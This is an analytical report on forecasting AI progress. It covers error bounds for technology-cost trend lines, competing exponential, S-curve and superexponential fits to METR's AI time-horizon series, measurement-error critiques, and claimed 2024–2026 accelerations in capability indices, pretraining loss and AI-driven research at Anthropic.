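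The error has two independent parts. The τ future shocks add up to a variance of $\tau K^2$. The estimated drift has a variance of $K^2/m$, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies that by $\tau^2$. The forecaster also has to estimate $K$ from the same few changes, which increases the expected squared error when measured in units of the estimate, $\hat{K}$:

$$E\!\left[\frac{\text{error}^2}{\hat{K}^2}\right] = \left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)\cdot\frac{m-1}{m-3}$$

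The next table gives the square root of this, the typical error in units of $\hat{K}$.

| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes | 10 yearly changes | 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 5.9 |

If $\hat{K}$ is 0.1, a forecast ten years ahead from ten yearly changes is typically wrong by a factor of 1.7, and one twenty years ahead by a factor of 2.4. Not knowing the slope adds as much error as random future changes do when the horizon is as long as the record, and more at longer horizons.

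Farmer and Lafond checked the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 hindcasts, each using only five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attributed the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of fast improvement tends to follow another. Single series were too short to estimate it reliably, so they used one value for all technologies, 0.63, chosen to match the errors. Averaging the estimates from individual series gives only about 0.25, so the larger value may also reflect other problems, such as trends that changed.

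Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, with a drift of −0.10 and a $K$ of 0.15 over 33 yearly changes. The middle forecast for 2030 is about $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars. With independent shocks, the chance that the 2030 price will be at or above the 2013 price is about 1%. Allowing for autocorrelation raises it to 5%, the figure Farmer and Lafond reported.

### Where straight lines held, and which technologies were counted

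Straight lines on a log scale held up across a wide range of rates of improvement. Among the 53 technologies, the cost of milk production fell by about 2% a year and the cost of transistors by about 40%. Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond used longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes they tried, as they would if the trends were steady. More than eleven years ahead, though, progress was on average slightly slower than the lines predicted. Faster technologies were also noisier, with $K$ roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, so forecasts from steep lines need wide margins of error.

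Trend lines failed for other technologies. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without a trend. The cost of American nuclear power rose two- or threefold, and for decades expert forecasts were about three times too low. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* examined the performance of 25 technologies in six markets and found that Moore's law did not hold for all the technologies even within one market. In the model it proposes, Step And Wait, performance stays flat and then jumps.

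Forecasts that include a cost floor can also be wrong. A 2019 study treated the raw materials in lithium-ion batteries separately because their prices might stop costs from falling. It forecast that one common type of battery would cost $170 to $201 per kilowatt-hour in 2023. Baumgärtner notes that the actual average was $146, partly because the price of cobalt had dropped.

The good record of straight lines also depends on which technologies were tested. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, among them nuclear power, crude oil and corn. They based this decision on each technology's full record, including years that a forecaster at the time would not have seen, so they were more likely to remove trends that stalled or reversed. They got similar errors when they repeated the analysis on random halves of the sample, but this doesn't test the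 effect of removing technologies because their costs had not fallen.

Of the remaining 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals. Many of their records end abruptly because they come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. They therefore don't cover the 1973 oil shock, which made the chemical industry's raw materials much more expensive.

Nagy and colleagues also required at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data, which few people compile for products that fail. Technologies chosen in advance include more failures. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* followed up 40 technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had named as breakthroughs, and only four had passed $10 billion in sales some 10 to 15 years later. Someone extending the first few years of a new technology's cost curve can't be sure it will survive, so the error formula, which comes from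 survivors, probably gives a lower limit on the forecast's error.

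## Is the growth in the length of tasks AI can do exponential, faster, or levelling off?

Cost forecasters could test their trend lines on dozens of technologies, many with decades of data, but the length of tasks AI can do is a single series that starts in 2019 and is based on a small number of leading models. Analysts have fitted an exponential, an S-curve and several superexponential curves to it, and the forecasts soon diverge.

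### How METR builds the series

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four file names is a shell script, take a person a few seconds, and the longest takes about 30 hours. METR timed skilled professionals on the tasks and used the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks it had no timings and used researchers' estimates. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times.

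Models fail more often on longer tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes people a time $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which $p$ is one half, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a typical β of 0.86, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. This curve is a logistic, but it describes one model's success across tasks of different lengths, so it is not evidence for or against an S-curve in progress over time.

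The second step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. In the 2025 paper, the line covered 12 models, from OpenAI's GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to its o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. Its slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

A long-range forecast depends much more on the slope of this line than on its height. Kwa and colleagues use the example of OpenAI's o1, whose horizon of 39 minutes is eight doublings short of a working month (167 hours). If the true horizons were half as long as measured, a model would reach one month 0.6 years later, but if the true doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

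### METR's case for two parameters

Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential because it fits very well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.96, while a linear curve and a hyperbola fit poorly. But $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for, and a straight line on a log scale will account for most of the variation in almost any trend that climbs from seconds to hours. In the nine-observation example, such a line has an $R^2$ of 0.98 even for a noise-free trend whose growth rate triples between the first observation and the last. The high $R^2$ therefore rules out linear growth in the horizon, but it is only weak evidence against a bend on the log scale.

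Their argument about the number of models is stronger. With 12 points, they expected curves with more parameters to overfit. A double exponential, whose logarithm grows exponentially, includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it always fits the same data at least as well. They also saw no sign of levelling off from which to estimate an S-curve's ceiling. By the one-standard-error rule, the ordinary exponential may well forecast better, but that doesn't show that the true trend is exponential.

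Kwa and colleagues thought that limits on computing power would slow the trend somewhat, and that training models to act over many steps would probably speed it up. They also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. An AI that matched human experts on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so growth would have to become superexponential before such a system arrived.

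Their forecast left all of this out. Extending the line gave a one-month horizon in about mid-2029, with an 80% interval roughly two years wide. They noted that the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025 would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in a trend based on seven models. The next section, on breakpoints, covers whether the pace really changed in 2024.

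### An S-curve with its inflection in June 2025

Ge and colleagues replied that the data support a plateau about as well as continued growth. Their logistic curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, five months before the last of their 15 models was released. Fitted inflection points are biased towards the present, so the date alone is weak evidence.

They compared five curves by their mean squared error in minutes. The last column of the table is the square root of that figure.

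| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical error, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | Errors in minutes | 27 | 5 |
| Two S-curves multiplied | Success on individual tasks | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Errors in logarithms | 340 | 18 |
| Two flexible splines multiplied | Success on individual tasks | 512 | 23 |
| Two exponentials multiplied | Success on individual tasks | 2,875 | 54 |

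The S-curve's error is a twelfth of the exponential's, but the comparison is misleading because only the S-curve was fitted to minimise the error in this table. The last row shows how much this matters. There, the product of two exponentials has eight times the error of METR's line. It includes a single exponential as a limiting case, so its error could not have been larger if both fits had minimised errors in minutes.

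An exponential fitted to METR's published horizons by minimising errors in minutes has a mean squared error of roughly 75. Most of the gap between the exponential's 340 and the S-curve's 27 therefore comes from the fitting rule, not the shape of the curve. The exponential's error is still nearly three times the S-curve's, but only when errors are measured in minutes, a scale on which the early models hardly count.

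That scale doesn't suit the data, because the noise in the horizons is roughly proportional to their size. In the figures that METR (2026) published with its revised task suite, the original 95% interval ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5. Both intervals extend about a factor of two above and below the estimate.

The curve's ceiling is twice the horizon on its inflection date, 6 June 2025. METR measured horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes on the inflection date, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

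A logistic curve with this ceiling and inflection date that also passes through o1's 39 minutes gives GPT-4 a horizon of 19 seconds, when METR measured 5.4 minutes. It gives GPT-2 about a ten-thousandth of a second, when METR measured two seconds. Errors this large would rule out the curve on a log scale, but when errors are measured in minutes, missing GPT-4 by five minutes adds less than 2 to the mean squared error.

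On the same tasks, METR had already estimated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, 40% above the 206-minute ceiling, although the 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes included the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with an estimate of about 12 hours on the revised suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, and even the lower end is well above the ceiling.

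Ge and colleagues took their second model more seriously as an explanation of the trend. It treats capability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the "reasoning" training that OpenAI introduced with o1, each following its own S-curve. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. This forecast was also too low. The last model in their data was at 173 minutes in November 2025, and doubling every 196 days from there gives only about six hours by July 2026. Opus 4.6 was measured at about twice that in February 2026.

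They also proved that if several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together, growth is exponential until the first inflection, then slows as the components level off one after another, and stops after the last. On a log scale the whole curve bends downwards. METR's series has if anything bent upwards since 2023, so a product of S-curves describes it well only if new components keep arriving.

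The useful part of Ge and colleagues' argument is that an exponential made of successive S-curves continues only as long as researchers keep finding new breakthroughs. No curve fitted to past data can show whether they will, so that is a question for people who know the field. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too. The failure of their fitted ceiling is evidence against an early plateau, but it doesn't weaken their general argument.

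### Four shapes with nearly the same score

A fairer comparison gives every curve the same data, scale and noise model. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, did this with METR's revised data in February 2026. METR first estimates each AI model's horizon, then fits a line as if those estimates were exact. Moss instead estimated task difficulty, model ability and the curve together. In this analysis, tasks that take humans longer are harder on average, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Each AI model's ability follows a curve based on its release date.

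Moss tried four curves for how ability changes over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. The quadratic gives faster than exponential growth, the power law can give faster or slower growth than that of an exponential, and the saturating curve levels off. The table gives the average estimated date, with a 95% interval, at which each curve reaches a horizon of one month and one of 125 years. The 125-year mark comes from the AI Futures group's forecasts of when AI will automate coding.

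| Ability over time | Parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The leave-one-out scores of the four curves differ by at most about 6 points, or about 3 with the older models Moss added. These gaps are small for a score summed over more than two hundred tasks and a dozen or more AI models. Leave-one-out scores are also a poor guide to long-range forecasts.

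The three growing curves reach a one-month horizon within ten months of each other, and a 125-year horizon within about two and a half years of each other. Going from one month to 125 years is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings, which takes 46 months on the line, 29 on the power law and 25 on the quadratic. The saturating curve levels off before reaching a one-month horizon.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. The same thing happened in the earlier example of a hyperbola with an unknown exponent. METR's poor hyperbolic fit therefore rules out only one particular hyperbola, and gentler singular curves remain possible.

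The data were more informative about whether growth is slower than exponential. The power law could have fitted such growth, but Moss found no support for it. The saturating curve still scored about as well as the others, and Moss concluded that the choice between the shapes depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

All the intervals in the table are too narrow, as Moss notes, because the model treats the human times as exact.

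### Does measurement error change the slope or only the level?

Most criticism of the time horizon concerns how it is measured, and a measurement error affects the choice of curve only if it changes the shape of the series. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a log scale without changing its slope. An error that grows from older to newer models changes the slope, and one that affects only the newest models mainly changes the curvature.

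Moss's largest correction, to the horizon at 80% success, is mostly of the first kind. Some tasks are much harder for AI than others that take people equally long, and Moss calculated that allowing for this makes 80% horizons about ten times shorter. METR's Thomas Kwa replied that METR's method already allows for much of it, and a statistician who works with METR reported 80% horizons about twice METR's from a similar model. The level is therefore seriously disputed. The effect on dates depends on the curve. In Moss's tables, the correction delays an 80% horizon of one month by 20 months if growth is exponential and by 11 months if it is quadratic, because the quadratic curve is superexponential and closes the gap faster.

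Errors that vary with task length are a bigger problem because they can change the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks whose lengths other people had estimated by reading them. For 2024 models, the doubling time was about 70 days on those tasks and 143 days on METR's own. The difference seems to come from underestimating how long the easy tasks take. METR timed people on four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, and the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating easy tasks makes weak models look weaker than they were, which steepens the trend.

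A change in METR's own tasks had a similar but smaller effect. The revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR reports that the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the horizons of older models fell and those of recent ones rose. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5 went from 138 to 214. The doubling time implied by those two models fell from 159 days to 109. Across all models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

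The quality of the long tasks matters too, since people had completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions. A March 2026 research note from METR examined the resulting uncertainty, mostly for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of what the suite could measure. No task took people more than 30 hours, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon depended heavily on the shape of the fitted success curve.

In one experiment in the note, counting Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve fall more gradually with task length, so it crosses 50% later. Using other reasonable success curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but hardly changed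 those of most other models.

Of the sources of error covered in the note, noise in the task lengths was the most uncertain. About 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are more likely than others to have overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7.6, with a very wide margin of error, but it made little difference to models before Opus 4.5.

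A correction like this barely changes the slope of the trend but has a much larger effect on its shape. On METR's figures, it would lengthen the average doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 by about 9%. Suppose the nine observations in the earlier example are models whose horizons truly double at every step, but the last is recorded as 12 hours instead of 7.6. The fitted slope rises by only 4%, but a quadratic fitted to the same points makes growth look about a third faster at the end of the series than at the start. An error in the newest model's measured horizon can therefore create most of the evidence for superexponential growth, or hide it.

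Equal multiples of the time a task takes humans may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let a task's difficulty for AI be any smoothly rising function of its human time, which they estimated with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart. Their method predicted held-out results better than the baseline on all 12 scores they calculated, and the improvement was largest for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

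Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted estimated ability instead of human time, and rescaled it to match, they got almost exactly METR's series. But they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI is not guaranteed to stay steady beyond 30 hours. The series can therefore bend because of the tasks as well as the models. If week-long tasks turn out to be hardly any harder for AI than day-long ones, the time horizon will jump without any unusual gain in ability.

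The latest and most reassuring check on the slope, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, including attempts that people had failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when failed attempts were included, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The check did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger experts. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

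### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026 the suite had too few hard tasks left to measure the best models well. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year.

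The next table compares a 40-hour horizon with earlier extrapolations. The two exponential rows start from a model's measured horizon and extrapolate at METR's doubling time.

| Extrapolation | Horizon for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| S-curve of Ge and colleagues | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 207 days, from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 | 13 hours |
| Cotra's median in January 2026, for the end of the year | 24 hours (middle 60%: 15 to 40) |
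| Doubling every 131 days, from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 | 37 hours (26 to 57) |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours |

The new tasks make the comparison rough, and the horizon could easily be off by a factor of two. But the 3.4-hour ceiling is too low by more than a factor of ten, which no plausible measurement error could explain. The 2025 paper's long-run line is too low by a factor of three, which is hard to explain by measurement error alone. Cotra had started from the same long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her median forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster. By March she had already called that forecast much too conservative.

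The exponential since 2023 gave the best prediction. Its range in the table comes only from the 95% interval for its doubling time, 107 to 161 days, and the reported figure falls near the middle. METR's faster scenario from 2025 is also still on course. At 3.6 months per doubling, task length would grow from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours in a little over seven months, around the middle of 2027.

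None of this settles whether growth is exponential or faster. The new doubling time of about 110 days (3.6 months) is just below Moss's interval for the exponential curve, 3.7 to 5.1 months. But changing the tasks in January had shortened METR's post-2023 doubling time by 34 days, which is more than the difference between the new figure and Moss's central estimate of 4.3 months. The saturating curve also remains possible, since its ceiling could be above 40 hours, though growth has shown no sign of levelling off.

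The trend covers tasks whose results a computer can check, and progress elsewhere is harder to chart. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. But they rated the best recent attempts "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ratings like these have no doubling time, so they can't show whether judgment is improving exponentially, but the results do limit what the time-horizon curve can forecast.

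There are reasons from outside the series to expect it to bend upwards. Horizons have now reached the tens of hours at which Kwa and colleagues expected AI to start automating much of AI research, and Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. The series could not yet show such a bend. If each doubling after Opus 4.5 took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 131 days, the curve would reach infinity in mid-2029. Yet it gives 46 hours for November 2026, against 37 for the plain exponential, and a 40-hour measurement that could be wrong by a factor of two would fit both. For November 2027 the two curves give about 1,100 hours and 250 hours, which METR should be able to tell apart if it can find tasks several months long and people to time on them.

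## Has AI progress changed speed, or do the fitted breaks mislead?

A measure can rise above its old trend line because it jumped once and then resumed its old pace, because its pace increased once, or because its pace keeps increasing. These cases can look alike for a year or more but lead to very different forecasts. In 2026 analysts reported changes of pace in AI test scores, time horizons and how accurately models predict text. They disagree about when the changes came, how large they were and whether AI itself caused them.

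### Eight curves on four measures

The broadest comparison is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which covers four measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The others are the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

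The mathematics tests differ in difficulty, so Epoch AI estimated a single ability for each model. The probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI then rescaled the abilities so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, for comparability with the ECI.

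It fitted eight curves to each measure by least squares. In the table, $y$ is the score (or the log of the time horizon) and $t$ is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Equation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | 2 |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | 4 |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint, chosen by BIC | 2 or 4 |
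| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | 3 |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | 3 |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$ | 4 |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | 3 |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0-t)$ | 3 |

The constraints on the last five parameters ruled out curves that slow down. The time horizon is already in logs, so the single line means exponential growth and the exponential means double-exponential growth.

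Epoch AI scored the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. The first window ended in June 2024 for the ECI and in January 2024 for the time horizon. The main score, which Epoch AI chose in advance, was the typical error over the six months after each window ended.

It also prepared the data in four ways. One kept only models that set a record on release, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, one by holding each record flat until the next and the other by drawing a straight line between records. The straight line prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same with all four.

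Separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. They started above the other models and improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

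Epoch AI used a generous test for near-ties. When each observation was an AI model, it dropped one at a time, and a curve joined the "best-performing" set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With fewer than twenty observations, a curve needs to beat the winner in only one trial to qualify. Epoch AI presents this as a rough guide to which fits are close, not a formal test.

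The reasoning split's win is not a forecasting success. Nobody could have drawn the second line in June 2024, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September, and Epoch AI chose the categories after seeing that these models had done well. There are also fewer than four separate six-month periods between the first ECI fit and the study's publication, so the overlapping forecasts mostly repeat the same test. The study does show that one line through the data from 2023 onward predicted later scores worse than curves that speed up.

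WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single line predicted it best. Epoch AI thinks its tight limits on attempts and tools may keep models from using what reinforcement learning taught them. But the series had only about a year of data before reasoning models appeared, so a break could easily go undetected. The three measures that accelerated cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train on them directly. A speed-up there may not extend to work that is harder to check.

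### How many models lie behind the 2024 breaks?

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the ECI's growth sped up by 90% in April 2024. It also finds a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons, dated to October 2024. One event could explain both if the fitted dates are rough, but the estimated dates themselves fall five months before and one month after the release of OpenAI's first reasoning models.

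The ECI's slope before the break is estimated from very little data. Epoch AI's table of scores contains fourteen records from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and only three are earlier than April 2024. The best score rose by 0.8 points in the year after GPT-4, from 125.8 to 126.6, but GPT-4's interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7. If its true score were 114.6, the rise that year would have been 12 points, close to the yearly pace after the break.

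The first estimate of a speed-up in time horizons was based on just as little data. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, METR's original report raised the possibility that time horizons had doubled every three to five months since 2024, based on only six models. A later update gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

Korenblit, a data science student, refitted METR's results for individual attempts and used a computer search to find a breakpoint. The search placed it in early 2024, more than half a year before Epoch AI's date for the same measure. Although the fitted slope of ability rose from 0.41 to 3.14 units a year, a method that weights models by how well they predict held-out data gave the broken line only 64% of the weight and the straight line the rest. Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win". An ordinary significance test would have exaggerated the evidence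 for a break, because the search chose the date from the same data.

Later data are better evidence than any of these fits. If o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 had doubled every three to five months, the figure would have reached 26 to 148 hours by November 2026. The roughly 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra fall within that range and well above METR's original long-run line. So the faster pace was real, even though six models were too few to establish it at the time. Its starting date remains uncertain, and a gradual speed-up through 2023 and 2024 would also be consistent with the later data.

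### A sevenfold break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 a much sharper break appeared in a different measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. This average is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

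*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. The company measured every model on the same held-out sample of its own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure as a basis for safety standards that developers could share.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to the series of 13 models, with a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also plotted.

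The change in pace is large in practical terms. At the new pace, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which raises the typical probability given to the correct token by 12%. The same drop would have taken more than five years at the old pace.

The ratio of seven is much less certain than the change in slope. Its denominator, the old slope, is close to zero, so small errors there change the ratio a lot. If the new slope is 0.156, an old slope of 0.039 gives a ratio of 4 and an old slope of 0.016 gives a ratio of 10, while the difference between the slopes only varies from 0.12 to 0.14 a year. METR reports the same range of ratios across different ways of fitting the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site.

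There are also reasons to doubt the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer one packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and the loss per token goes up even when the model is no worse. Without a correction, the change would have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the old slope look too flat, but it can't explain a break in 2026.

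### Faster research or a delayed scale-up?

Mowshowitz takes the curve as further evidence that AI progress is speeding up. The forum writer gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and around March 2026 it finished a new base model, code-named Spud. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research progress arriving together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used computing power that was already available. The base model of GPT-6.2 Astra came about five or six months after Spud, long enough for another training run of three or four months. gw does not claim to know this is right, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

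The shape of the curve fits that explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model released in February 2025, which scores about the same as GPT-5.5. OpenAI had already reached that loss by training a bigger model and then went back to smaller ones, so some of the apparent break comes from which sizes of model it chose to train and when.

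If the flat years were the anomaly, the recent pace is better compared with the average over the whole period. The two fitted segments add up to a fall of roughly 0.2 since GPT-3.5, or 0.04 to 0.05 a year, which is twice the slope before the break and less than a third of the slope after it. If a delayed scale-up caused the recent fall, it was a one-time catch-up, and the pace should drop back towards that average. Faster research would keep the pace near 0.156 a year or push it higher.

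Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help separate the two explanations. The new models should fall on the old curve of loss against computing power if OpenAI only trained bigger models, and below it if its methods improved faster.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR reportedly attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's curve being nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not comparable. The curves still favour a mixed reading, in which something sped up at both companies but OpenAI's earlier stall makes its break look several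 times larger than the change in the field.

### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

METR had already used another method to estimate a change of pace at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, looked at internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the numbers.

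The main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choices matter at least as much as the noise. At the low end, the rate has barely changed. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this gap could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

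METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The public can't check either judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the estimate would imply if AI is the cause. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose each supplies half of the growth. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, the contribution from algorithms must rise from half the original growth rate to one and a half times it, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses two to three times. Experiments also need compute, and if compute and labour matter equally, the effective speed-up in researchers'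 labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also makes ideas harder to find at a faster rate, so after some months the labour speed-up needs to be about ten times. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times, which roughly matches, but such self-reports are weak evidence.

The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), objects that the field has not sped up twice. The ECI's 2024 break was a break in the scores of OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's scores show no break in 2024 but one of about the same size in late 2025. If so, each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, and Anthropic's speed-up may simply have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. AI agents were also too weak to do much research in 2024, so the pace of progress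 can double without AI doing much of the research.

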